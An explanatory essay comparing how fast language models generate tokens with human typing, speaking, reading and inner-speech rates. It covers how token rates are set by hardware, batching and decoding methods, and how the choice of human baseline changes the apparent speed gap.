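# Comparing the speed at which language models generate text with the speed at which people type and think

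## Tokens, typing speed and what the comparison is meant to show

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generates text in small units called tokens. Its token rate is the number of tokens it generates per second in a single piece of text. At 100 tokens per second, a model writes about 75 English words in a second, and a quick typist needs more than a minute to type the same number. People who write about AI often express this gap as a single ratio, and some treat that ratio as a measure of how fast the model thinks.

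The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the speed comparison matters because future AIs could be much faster than people even if they turn out not to be much more intelligent. His reasons are that circuits switch far faster than neurons and that no law of nature limits thought to human speed. He recommends demonstrations of very fast text generation as a way to get a feel for such a system. His argument concerns future AIs that match people in ability. Applying the same arithmetic to a present model and a typist requires the further assumptions that typing can stand in for human work and that tokens can stand in for the model's work.

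### Tokens, forward passes and chains of thought

A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. A separate program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Common words stay whole, with the space in front attached, while the tokenizer's unusual name, "tiktoken", splits into three.

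Three words took six tokens there, but ordinary English uses fewer tokens per word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token, so 100 tokens make about 75 words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens for the Gemini models. These are estimates for English, and another model's tokenizer can split the same passage into a different number of tokens.

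To produce a token, the model runs its input through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass. This gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four. A customer-support model receives the input "refund order please", and the candidates for the next token are to look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. Their scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

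Each pass needs the token from the pass before, so the passes cannot run in parallel. Generating n tokens takes n serial steps (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026), and extra hardware does not change that count. *Mind the Delay* (Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases. The model first processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of its response, then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. A long answer therefore takes far more time to generate than a prompt of the same length takes to process. *A Survey on Parallel Text Generation* (2025) covers methods for generating several tokens at once, but still describes one-at-a-time generation as the normal case.

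Some of this text is a chain of thought, which a model writes to work through a problem before or while it answers. The model generates it in the same loop as the answer, with one forward pass per token. Some services hide it, so a user can see a two-line reply after a long stretch of generation. OpenAI counts hidden reasoning tokens as output and charges for them. *Exstill*, a 2026 paper on a chip for fast text generation, examined eight episodes of a customer-service agent, a model that calls tools and writes to customers on its own. Reasoning made up 86% of the tokens the agent wrote, and the other 14% went to the customers and the tools.

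### From tokens per second to words per minute

With three-quarters of a word per token, the conversion is a single multiplication:

words per minute = tokens per second × 0.75 × 60 = tokens per second × 45

At 0.75 words per token, 50 tokens per second is 2,250 words per minute, and 100 tokens per second is 4,500. Using Google's range of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens, 100 tokens per second is between 3,600 and 4,800 words per minute.

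Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, used the same conversion in an experiment on how text speed affects people's opinion of an AI writing tool. They note that typing rarely exceeds 120 words per minute, or about 2.67 tokens per second. Their fastest setting was 6,000 words per minute, or about 133 tokens per second, which they chose to approximate GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Willison (2026), in *How fast is 10 tokens per second really?*, points to a small web app by Mike Veerman that imitates model output at 5 to 800 tokens per second. That is 225 to 36,000 words per minute, so even the slowest setting is faster than a very fast typist.

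The researcher Ege Erdil compared typing speed with token generation in the comments under his January 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, which argued against inferring an AI's speed of thought from the clock rate of its chips. One commenter replied that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does the task "far far faster" than people. Erdil objected that the phrase lumps together gaps of very different sizes. He estimated that a person typing quickly writes perhaps one word per second and that a model generating 50 tokens per second writes maybe 20 words, which makes the model 20 times faster. For multiplying 32-bit whole numbers, he put the computer's lead at a factor of ten billion or more. The rest of the thread was largely about which tasks allow such a comparison.

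Erdil's figure of 20 words per second from 50 tokens per second implies only 0.4 words per token. At the usual 0.75, the same model writes about 37 words per second, and the gap grows to about 1.6 orders of magnitude. Erdil offered his figure as a rough one, and his point still holds, because 1.6 orders of magnitude is far less than ten. But 37 is a better starting point for further calculations with the ratio, because it is nearly twice his figure.

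His 50 tokens per second is also a rate for one sequence, in which every token depends on those before it. A machine that serves many users at once has a far higher total rate, called its throughput. *Exponential Shift* (2025), an essay on AI and work, compares one person's 5,000 to 20,000 tokens per hour, or roughly 60 to 250 words per minute, with an AI that can process millions of tokens at the same time. The AI figure can only be a total over work done in parallel, so a fair comparison would be with an office full of people. Throughput can also rise while each user's token rate falls. On a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, sixteen agents together get more tokens per second than one agent alone, but according to *Exstill* each agent's turn then takes longer.

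### The rate ratio and the task speed-up

Erdil's factor of 20 is a rate ratio: a model's token rate, converted to words, divided by a human rate, in this case typing. Most people who ask how much faster AI is want to know something else, namely how much sooner the work would be finished. That is the task speed-up, the time a person needs for a task divided by the time the model needs to do it equally well. It has its own formula:

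S = T / (N / r + W)

Here T is the person's time and r is the token rate. N is the number of tokens the model generates per task, including its chain of thought and any failed attempts. W is the time the model spends waiting, without generating tokens, for a tool, a test, another person or the start of a response.

The denominator is a standard engineering calculation. Ismayilov (2026), in *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing*, computes an agent's time the same way, as the delay before the first token, plus the output tokens divided by the token rate, plus the time of each tool call multiplied by the number of calls. He assumes that the calls run one after another. If a model keeps generating while a tool runs, W should include only the time in which generation stops. The token rate r is an average. Patel and colleagues consider estimates based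 on average rates too coarse for routing requests in a data centre, because requests on the same machine compete and slow each other down. An average is precise enough here because the speed-up will be quoted to only one or two digits.

Typing speed does not appear in the formula. T already includes the time spent typing, along with reading, planning, looking things up and writing text that the writer later deletes. If typing takes up a tenth of someone's afternoon, doubling their typing speed saves them 5% of the afternoon.

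A little algebra shows when the two ratios agree. Suppose the finished text has L words. The person types h words per second and spends a further time P on everything other than typing. The model gets k words out of each token and writes E tokens that do not end up in the text. Then

S = (L / h + P) / ((L / k + E) / r + W)

If P, E and W are all zero, L cancels and S = r × k / h, which is the rate ratio. The speed-up therefore equals the rate ratio if the person spends all their time typing, the model writes only the final text, and there is no waiting. Time the person spends not typing raises the speed-up relative to the rate ratio, while extra tokens and waiting lower it. These effects could cancel out by chance in a particular task.

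Copying out a text meets the conditions. A person who types 60 words per minute copies 600 words in 10 minutes. The model generates the same 600 words as 800 tokens, which takes 8 seconds at 100 tokens per second if we ignore the short delay at the start. The speed-up is 600 seconds divided by 8, or 75. The rate ratio is the model's 4,500 words per minute divided by the person's 60, also 75.

If the same person composes 600 words of their own, the job takes about 32 minutes. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a 1999 study by Karat and colleagues in which adults composed original text at roughly 19 words per minute. Typing speed and token rate stay the same, and the rate ratio is 75 in every row of the table below.

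| Task | Person's time | Tokens per task | Waiting time | Task speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 600 words | 10 min | 800 | none | 75 |
| Compose 600 words; the model writes only the final text | 32 min | 800 | none | about 240 |
| Compose 600 words; 86% of the model's tokens are reasoning | 32 min | 5,700 | none | about 33 |
| The same, with 20 tool calls | 32 min | 5,700 | 19 s | about 25 |

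The last two rows use inputs from other kinds of work. The 86% is the customer-service agent's share. The waiting time uses the median of 0.97 seconds per tool call in *Held While Waiting* (2026), based on 30 calls to two public web services used as stand-in tools. Nobody measured an essay here, and the table also assumes that the model's essay is as good as the person's. But the inputs are realistic enough to show how much the speed-up can change, here by a factor of nearly ten, while the rate ratio stays the same.

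The waiting time also limits how much a faster model helps. Doubling the token rate to 200 doubles the rate ratio to 150, but in the last row it raises the speed-up only from 25 to about 39. As r grows, N / r approaches zero and S approaches T / W, so the speed-up in that row can't exceed about 98. *Timely Machine* (2026), a paper on agents with deadlines, considers the extreme case in which tools take much longer than generation. Generation speed then has little effect on the total time, and tool speed largely determines how many rounds of work the agent can complete before its deadline.

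## What sets a model's token rate

A model's token rate depends on how long a forward pass takes and how many tokens it produces. Much of that time is spent moving data, often far more than is spent on arithmetic. Operators can shorten the pass by spending more money per token, so they can run the same model at several token rates at once.

### One generation step

While the model processes a prompt, it stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that later steps don't have to recompute them. In each generation step, the chips read the model's weights and the KV cache for the text so far from memory. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training. The layers run one after another because each needs the previous layer's output. After the software picks a token, the model adds that token's keys and values to the cache.

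Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how long this step takes for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. For a user with an 8,000-token prompt, reading the KV cache adds about half a microsecond. The arithmetic for that user's token also takes less than a microsecond, and the chips can do it while they read from memory.

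On those figures, a lone user would get more than 1,100 tokens per second. Real racks are much slower. Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached only about 30% of their nominal memory speed, and that each token took a further 5 milliseconds for things like scheduling and communication between chips. With both corrections, each token takes about 8 milliseconds, or roughly 125 tokens per second. Faster memory would not remove the fixed 5 milliseconds, which is more than half of that time.

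### Erdil's estimate of 50 tokens per second

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil estimated the token rate by counting the matrix multiplications that have to wait for one another. A GPU's clock ticks about once per nanosecond, but an Nvidia A100 needs about 4.5 microseconds to do any matrix multiplication at all. It needs about 100 microseconds for one that is large enough to use the chip efficiently. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications in series per layer:

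100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token = 50 tokens per second

The 100-microsecond figure applies if the operator wants to keep the chips busy. An operator who tolerates idle chips can split each multiplication into small pieces and spread them over many chips. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens per second if the chips could exchange their results instantly. So 50 tokens per second was an estimate of what was economical on the hardware of the time, well below the physical limit.

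Cerebras builds a chip 57 times the size of Nvidia's H100, with 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, according to Willison in *16 posts tagged “llm-performance”* on his blog. Keeping weights next to the cores reduces the time spent reading them, and a larger chip exchanges data with other chips less often. Developers also now store weights in fewer bits, and many use mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the weights for each token. The layers still have to run one after another. Removing some of them increases speed but lowers the quality of the output, as Erdil pointed out in the comments.

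### Batch size

Reading hundreds of gigabytes to produce one token is wasteful, so operators process many users' texts in the same pass. They read each weight once and use it for every text in the batch. For a model on a single chip with short texts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token as the larger of two quantities:

- reading time = size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth
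- arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ arithmetic operations per second

Generating a token takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. When the batch is small, reading the weights from memory takes longer than this arithmetic, so adding a user barely slows generation. Beyond a certain batch size, the arithmetic takes longer, and each extra user slows everyone down.

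At first, serving more users at once raises total throughput much more than it slows each user. The calculator in *How fast can an LLM go?* gives an example with a model of about 70 billion weights running on two H100 chips and serving 64 users, each with about 1,500 tokens of context. Each step reads 69.3 gigabytes of weights and 16.1 gigabytes of KV cache, which takes 12.75 milliseconds. Each user gets 78 tokens per second, for a total throughput of about 5,000 tokens per second. With a single user, the same formula gives 96 tokens per second. Serving 64 users instead of one therefore increases throughput 52-fold, while each user waits about a fifth longer per token. These are theoretical limits, and most of the real systems in the comparison reached 20% to 50% of them.

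Long texts reduce the benefit of batching, because every user has a separate KV cache. On Epoch AI's rack, throughput stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users when prompts have 8,000 tokens, and at about 130 when they have 25,000. The savings also shrink as a batch fills up. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests of a medical model, WiNGPT, in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, cut costs by a factor of 2.6.

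### More chips for one text

The opposite strategy uses many chips to speed up each text. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt works out how far this could go. He cuts each weight matrix into square blocks and gives every chip one block. If the operator then shrinks both the side of the blocks and the batch size by a factor of k, each chip has 1/k³ as much arithmetic to do. But the chip works at only 1/k of its full speed because it spends more of its time waiting for data, so the multiplication finishes k² times faster. The throughput per chip falls by a factor of k. With k = 3, a model would run nine times faster and each token would cost three times as much.

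Steinhardt estimated that a cluster of A100s would take 4 to 5 microseconds per multiplication. A model such as DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 160 multiplications in series, would complete a forward pass in about 0.7 milliseconds, or generate about 1,400 tokens per second. Reaching that speed would require between 512 and 2,048 GPUs. He noted that memory and network delays would eventually stop the gains in speed, but left them out of the k² rule.

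Those delays turn out to matter a great deal. After each multiplication the chips have to combine their partial results, and this takes longer the more chips there are. Erdil adds it to the reading time. With his assumptions of four such exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop between chips, the fastest possible generation follows

time per token = 8 microseconds × layers × (√chips − 1) + weights in bytes ÷ (chips × bandwidth per chip)

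Adding chips increases the time spent on exchanges between them but reduces the time spent reading the weights, so beyond a certain number, more chips slow the model down. For Llama 3 70B, Meta's model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers, the fastest setup uses 26 H100s. For each token, the exchanges then take about 2.6 milliseconds and the reading 1.6, which allows 234 tokens per second. With 52 chips, the formula gives about 210. For GPT-4, Erdil estimates a maximum of 56 tokens per second on 173 chips, based on a rumoured description of its design.

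This is a strong objection to using the k² rule for large values of k. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, agrees that without latency, operators could quadruple speed for every doubling of cost per token indefinitely, and gives latency as the reason they do not. However, the maximum speeds are for H100s generating one token per pass, and newer chips or several tokens per pass can exceed them.

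### Larger models are slower, but less than proportionally

Erdil's formula implies, as a rule of thumb, that speed varies inversely with the square root of the number of weights, if depth grows with size in the usual way. A model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit this well. Erdil cites best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights.

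Steinhardt reported a similar relationship in 2023 for Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. Lev McKinney ran the tests on a single A100. He had each model count upwards from 1, cut it off after a set number of tokens, and repeated this for lengths from 100 to 1,900. He fitted a line to the times to separate the startup delay from the time per token. The smallest model, with 70 million weights, generated about 530 tokens per second, and the largest, with 12 billion, about 30. Across the family, a model k times larger was about k^0.6 times slower, so a model ten times larger ran at about a quarter of the speed.

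The exponents nearly agree, but the causes probably differ. A single GPU spends no time communicating with other chips. If reading the weights took all of its time, a model ten times larger would be ten times slower. The gentler slope suggests fixed overheads that affect small models most. In the same tests, run through OpenAI's public interface in April 2023, GPT-4 generated about 8 tokens per second and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 27. Those speeds are now outdated, but arguments that equated AI speed with human speed in 2023 often relied on similar figures.

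### More than one token per pass

The discussion so far covers only the case where a forward pass yields one token. In general, the token rate is the number of tokens per pass divided by the time per pass, and there are several ways to get more than one token from a pass.

Speculative decoding uses a small, fast model to draft the next few tokens. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass and keeps the tokens that match its own predictions. The check takes little longer than generating one token, because the chips read the weights only once either way. According to Epoch AI's summary of the 2025 paper, the method can double generation speed at no extra cost or loss of quality. By May 2026, Epoch AI put the speedup from the best implementations at threefold for a fixed batch size. The speedup is greater for predictable text, because the large model accepts longer runs of drafted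 tokens.

With multi-token prediction, developers train the main model to predict several tokens ahead in one pass. Those tokens can serve as the draft, which makes the separate small model unnecessary.

Diffusion language models generate many tokens at once instead of working in a fixed left-to-right order. According to an online commenter whom Willison quotes, the model starts with a text of blanks and predicts all of them at once. The software keeps, say, a tenth of the predictions and runs the model again on the partly filled text, so the text is complete after ten passes. Google's Gemini Diffusion generated 857 tokens per second when Willison tried it in May 2025, and its open successor DiffusionGemma generated at least 500 in June 2026. Google compared Gemini Diffusion's quality to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. For a diffusion model, the token rate is a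 poor measure of serial steps, since one pass can settle a hundred tokens or more.

### Why published speeds are hard to compare

Tokenizers differ, so two models with the same token rate can write at different speeds in words. If one model averages 60 words per 100 tokens and the other averages 80, the second writes a third more words in the same time.

Published rates also leave out the wait before the response starts. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI services, defines output speed on its *Claude Fable 5* page as the tokens per second that arrive after the first chunk of text. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists two measures that include the wait, the time to the first token of the answer and the time for a 500-token response. Both include the model's "thinking" time.

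Hidden reasoning can make that difference very large. At its highest effort setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task in a set of benchmarks by Artificial Analysis (2026). Artificial Analysis lists a speed of 54 tokens per second for this setting, so generating that many tokens takes more than eight minutes, even if the visible answer is short. At the low setting, the first token of the answer arrived after 2.46 seconds.

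Published token rates also depend on what kind of number a company reports. "Up to 750 tokens per second" is a best case. OpenAI's price list for its faster service, *Fast mode for API Customers*, has a 99% guarantee of more than 80 tokens per second for the model GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closer to a worst case. A benchmarking company's measurement falls between the two and varies with server load.

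### Speeds in late 2026

At standard prices, leading models generate 50 to 80 tokens per second. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a rate of 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in summer 2026. Artificial Analysis measured two models from September, GPT-6 Astra at 54 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 62.2, the latter reported in *Claude Fable 5.1*. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which costs less than Fable 5.1 and is up to 30% faster, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. A 30% increase over 62.2 would bring it to at most 81 tokens per second.

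Customers can pay for faster generation. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 at 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. OpenAI's Fast mode is also up to 2.5 times faster than standard, and its *Fast mode* guide lists GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the standard price. The largest increase came on 13 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard rate.

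| Model and mode | Date | Tokens per second | Basis | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 54 | measured by Artificial Analysis | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 62 | measured by Artificial Analysis | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | up to 81 | calculated from Anthropic's 30% | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | November 2026 | up to about 200 | calculated from Anthropic's factor of 2.5 | $80 |
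| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | July 2026 | over 80 | guaranteed by OpenAI | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | August 2026 | up to 750 | stated by OpenAI | limited preview |

OpenAI's newest large model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has an Ultrafast mode that generates tokens up to 4.5 times as fast as its standard mode, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. In ChatGPT, individual subscribers need the $500-a-month plan to use Ultrafast with Astra. The model costs $40 per million output tokens according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

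The standard rates are close to Erdil's January 2024 figure of 50 tokens per second. That does not confirm his derivation, since GPT-5.6 Sol can run 14 times as fast on its Ultrafast tier. Operators have probably used much of the improvement in hardware to run larger models and lower prices. The comparison with people depends on the tier. On the standard tier, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 40 times as fast as someone who types 60 words per minute, and on the Ultrafast tier the same model writes about 560 times as fast.

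The price of faster generation is falling. In February 2026, Anthropic charged six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times the speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By November, the same speedup cost twice the normal price on Fable 5.2. Under Steinhardt's rule, it would multiply the cost by the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6, though prices also reflect what customers will pay. Demand for speed comes largely from agents. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* explains that each step of an agent's work waits for the previous one, so the delays add up.

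Smaller models are much faster still. In February 2026, Willison recorded more than 1,200 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a reduced version of a programming model. When he asked it and the full model to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the full model took much longer but drew a much better pelican. In the same month, the start-up Taalas showed a chip built to run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model released in July 2024. Taalas had compressed the model's weights to between 3 and 6 bits each, and the chip ran it at 17,000 tokens per second, or about 765,000 words per minute.

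### How much faster models could run

Gwern thinks these speeds are still far from the limit. His *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a demonstration in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights finished a programming task on Cerebras hardware in 1,500 milliseconds. He would not be surprised if combined improvements cut this to about 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150.

Some of Gwern's proposals shorten the forward pass. Developers could merge several layers into one wide layer, run chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, or build the finished weights directly into the circuits. Others reduce the number of tokens without changing the token rate. A programming language made for language models could express a program in far fewer tokens, and training could compress a long chain of thought into a few forward passes. His factor of 150 is therefore a forecast about task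 time, and measuring tokens per second would capture only part of it.

The Taalas chip shows that one of the routes works, at least for a small model. Whether the gains multiply is much less certain. Using fewer layers and using fewer bits both tend to lower quality, and a model already weakened by one may tolerate less of the other. Gwern calls the 10 milliseconds a guess and doubts that anyone would need complicated programs that quickly.

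A chip engineer commenting on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* imagined a separate multiplying circuit for every weight. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. Erdil doubted the estimate, because signals need time to cross that much hardware and later layers have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer answered that many smaller chips with optical links could keep up the speed. But he did not expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower systems shared by many users bring in more revenue from the same silicon.

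## What human rate to compare with: typing, speaking, reading or inner speech

The human rates used in the rate ratio run from 19 to about 4,200 words per minute, and the choice among them can change whether the model or the person is faster. Steinhardt put GPT-4's speed in April 2023 at 370 words per minute and human thinking at 380, which made the two about equally fast. GPT-4 was about seven times as fast as a person typing at an average speed of 52 words per minute, but about one-eleventh as fast as the highest estimate for inner speech, the silent talking that people do in their heads.

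### Typing and composing

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) tested 168,960 volunteers on a typing website. Each volunteer memorised and typed 15 short sentences, one at a time, as quickly and accurately as possible. The average speed was 52 words per minute. The slowest tenth typed fewer than about 26, the fastest tenth more than about 78, and a few people reached 120 or more. In older studies, professional typists typed 60 to 75 words per minute.

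These volunteers had come to the site to test their typing. Their average age was 24.5 and 72% had taken a typing course, so the general population may well be slower. The test timed people only from the first keypress to the last, which excluded the time they spent reading the sentence, so the 52 words per minute reflects almost entirely how fast their fingers moved.

In typing research, a "word" is any five characters. At OpenAI's figure of four characters per token, a model that generates 100 tokens per second produces 4,800 of these words per minute, compared with 4,500 ordinary words. The difference is too small to matter here.

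People write much more slowly when composing than when copying. In the 1999 study by Karat and colleagues, participants copied text at 33 words per minute but composed at 19. Most of the difference comes from pauses. Alamargot and colleagues wrote in 2007 that pauses can take up to 60 or 70% of total writing time. People drafting an essay backspace more than people copying text, and they pause longer before words and sentences to work out what comes next. Someone who types at 52 words per minute but pauses 65% of the time averages 18 words per minute. This is close to Karat's 19, but partly by luck, since Karat's participants copied text more slowly than 52 words per minute.

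Typing and thinking affect each other, so they aren't two separate blocks of time. Medimorec and Risko (2017) describe an experiment by Alves and colleagues in which slower typists paused more often and wrote in shorter bursts when writing stories, presumably because finding the keys took attention away from the story. But faster input helps less with composing than with copying. On smartphones, dictation is faster than typing for both, but by a smaller margin when people compose.

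Outside the laboratory, much of the work at a keyboard adds no text. Whiteside, Archer and colleagues (1982) logged the keystrokes of secretaries and other office workers during their normal editing. About half of the keystrokes entered text, a quarter moved the cursor, an eighth deleted something, and the remaining eighth did everything else. At that mix, someone who presses keys at a rate of 52 words per minute adds only 26 words of text per minute, some of which they later delete. People with a mouse probably use the cursor keys less today.

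For programmers, the relevant share is even smaller. Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, recorded what 78 professional developers did on their computers over about 3,100 working hours. The developers spent about 58% of that time understanding code and about 5% editing it. Even if they typed for all of the editing time, typing instantly would save them only about 5% of their working hours.

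The composing rate is more informative than the copying rate because it is the number of finished words divided by all the time the writer needed, including pauses. A ratio based on the copying rate of 52 words per minute compares a model only with how fast people can type.

### Speaking, listening and reading

Steinhardt collected several other human rates in an appendix to his 2023 forecast. For speaking and reading, he used a 2009 review by Rayner and Clifton, which gives 120 to 200 words per minute for normal speech and 250 to 350 for skilled reading. He chose 160 and 300. For listening, he relied on experiments with sped-up recordings, which people can follow at two or more times the normal rate. He assumed two to three times and arrived at about 400 words per minute.

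Of these, speaking is the most similar to generation by a language model. A speaker also produces words one after another, often without knowing how the sentence will end, and is not slowed by a keyboard. For an off-the-cuff answer, 160 words per minute is a reasonable human rate, and a model at 100 tokens per second is 28 times faster. That rate is much too high for a carefully argued report, because nobody can dictate one at conversational speed.

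Reading and listening are ways of taking in text, which a model does when it processes its prompt. Dividing a model's output speed by a person's reading speed therefore compares writing with reading. The figure of 400 for listening is also closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate, since few people listen to everything at two and a half times normal speed.

Reading speed is useful for judging how fast a model has to be for its user. At 300 words per minute, a person reads about 6.7 tokens per second. GPT-6 Astra generates 54 tokens per second, about eight times as many. Someone who reads every word gains little from a faster model, except a shorter wait for the end of the text. The extra speed mainly helps with text that nobody reads, such as hidden reasoning and an agent's intermediate steps.

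### Inner speech and Korba's experiment

Steinhardt chose 380 words per minute as the speed of human thought. His figures for inner speech were 380 for "elliptic" thought, which consists of fragments, and about 4,200 for the same thought written out in full sentences. He settled on 380 because most of the rates he had found were between 300 and 400. That is weak support, because reading, listening and inner speech are different activities, and similar rates for them don't show that thinking runs at the same speed.

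Both inner-speech figures come from one experiment, reported in *The Rate of Inner Speech* (Korba, 1990; Steinhardt's citation gives the year as 2016). Participants solved short verbal problems in silence while electrodes recorded activity in their speech muscles. After each problem, they reported the fragments of inner speech they had used, which gave the elliptical word count. They then expanded those fragments into a full statement of how they had solved the problem, which gave the extended word count. Each rate is the word count divided by the solving time.

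Suppose someone solves a problem in three seconds and reports 19 words of inner speech, a rate of 380 words per minute. If their full explanation runs to 210 words, dividing it by the same three seconds gives 4,200 words per minute. But those 210 words didn't go through the person's head in three seconds. The higher figure measures how much text it takes to explain a thought to someone else, so a more talkative participant would appear to think faster.

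The lower figure has problems too. People had to remember their inner speech, and they may not be able to tell the words they used from words that only describe their thoughts. The muscle recordings can show that something like silent speech took place, but not how many words it contained. Short verbal problems are also the kind of task on which people are most likely to think in words.

Other researchers avoided relying on remembered word counts by having people recite the same words silently and aloud. *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language* (Lœvenbruck, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2018) reviews this work and cites four studies that found silent recitation faster and three that found similar speeds. Silent recitation might be somewhat faster because inner speech does not have to wait for the tongue to move or for the speaker to breathe, as the French writer Egger pointed out in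 1881.

Recitation differs from thinking up something new, so Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults time themselves producing the first sentence that came to mind, sometimes silently and sometimes aloud. Inner speech was only slightly faster, and the researchers acknowledged that self-timing is imprecise. A 2026 paper on pupil size, *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, used counting instead. People who counted quickly aloud also counted quickly in their heads, with a correlation above 0.85 in all three experiments. They got further when counting silently in only one of the experiments.

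These results make it unlikely that inner speech in full sentences reaches even 380 words per minute, let alone 4,200. If it is only slightly faster than talking, its rate is perhaps 160 to 200 words per minute.

Korba's participants and Netsell's were probably using different forms of inner speech. *The ConDialInt Model* (Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues, 2019) describes inner speech as ranging from expanded to condensed. Expanded inner speech has full sentences and a voice that the person can "hear". The most condensed form has only meaning, without sounds or grammar. Netsell's participants produced the expanded kind on request. Korba's fragments were partly condensed, and his extended count was made after they were translated back into sentences.

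There is still an argument for using the 4,200, because language models tend to spell things out and, as Steinhardt noted, each word from a model therefore accomplishes less than a word from a person. If a model needs 210 words of reasoning for a step that a person takes with 19, comparing it with 380 words per minute overstates the model's speed by a factor of eleven. But the full statement may also contain explanations that the person never had to think through, so the 4,200 is best read as an upper limit for this kind of problem.

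### One model against every rate

Some forecasters have assumed a speed of thought without measuring one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used 100 tokens per minute in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), an order-of-magnitude guess based on people's internal monologue. That is 75 words per minute, less than half the speed of ordinary speech. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that people think at 10 words per second, or 600 words per minute. The two assumptions differ by a factor of eight, so estimates of AI labour that use them to convert tokens into human working time differ by the same factor.

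The table compares each human rate with the same model, which generates 100 tokens per second, or 4,500 words per minute.

| Human rate | Words per minute | Where the figure comes from | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing at a keyboard | 19 | Karat's 1999 study | 237 |
| Copying at a keyboard | 33 | Karat's 1999 study | 136 |
| Copying, average volunteer | 52 | Dhakal and colleagues | 87 |
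| Typing, quick typist | 60 | round figure | 75 |
| Thinking, according to Aschenbrenner | 75 | assumption | 60 |
| Copying, fastest tenth of volunteers | over 78 | Dhakal and colleagues | under 58 |
| Speaking | 160 | Rayner and Clifton, via Steinhardt | 28 |
| Reading | 300 | Rayner and Clifton, via Steinhardt | 15 |
| Inner speech, fragments | 380 | Korba | 12 |
| Listening to sped-up speech | 400 | Steinhardt's estimate | 11 |
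| Thinking, according to *AI 2027* | 600 | assumption | 7.5 |
| Inner speech, written out in full | 4,200 | Korba | 1.1 |

The highest ratio is about 220 times the lowest, while the fastest tier of GPT-5.6 Sol is 14 times as fast as the standard tier. It is therefore easier to make the ratio impressive or unimpressive by changing the human rate than by changing the model.

Converting tokens to words adds a smaller uncertainty. Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word was more realistic than the usual four-thirds. At 2 tokens per word, every ratio in the table falls by a third.

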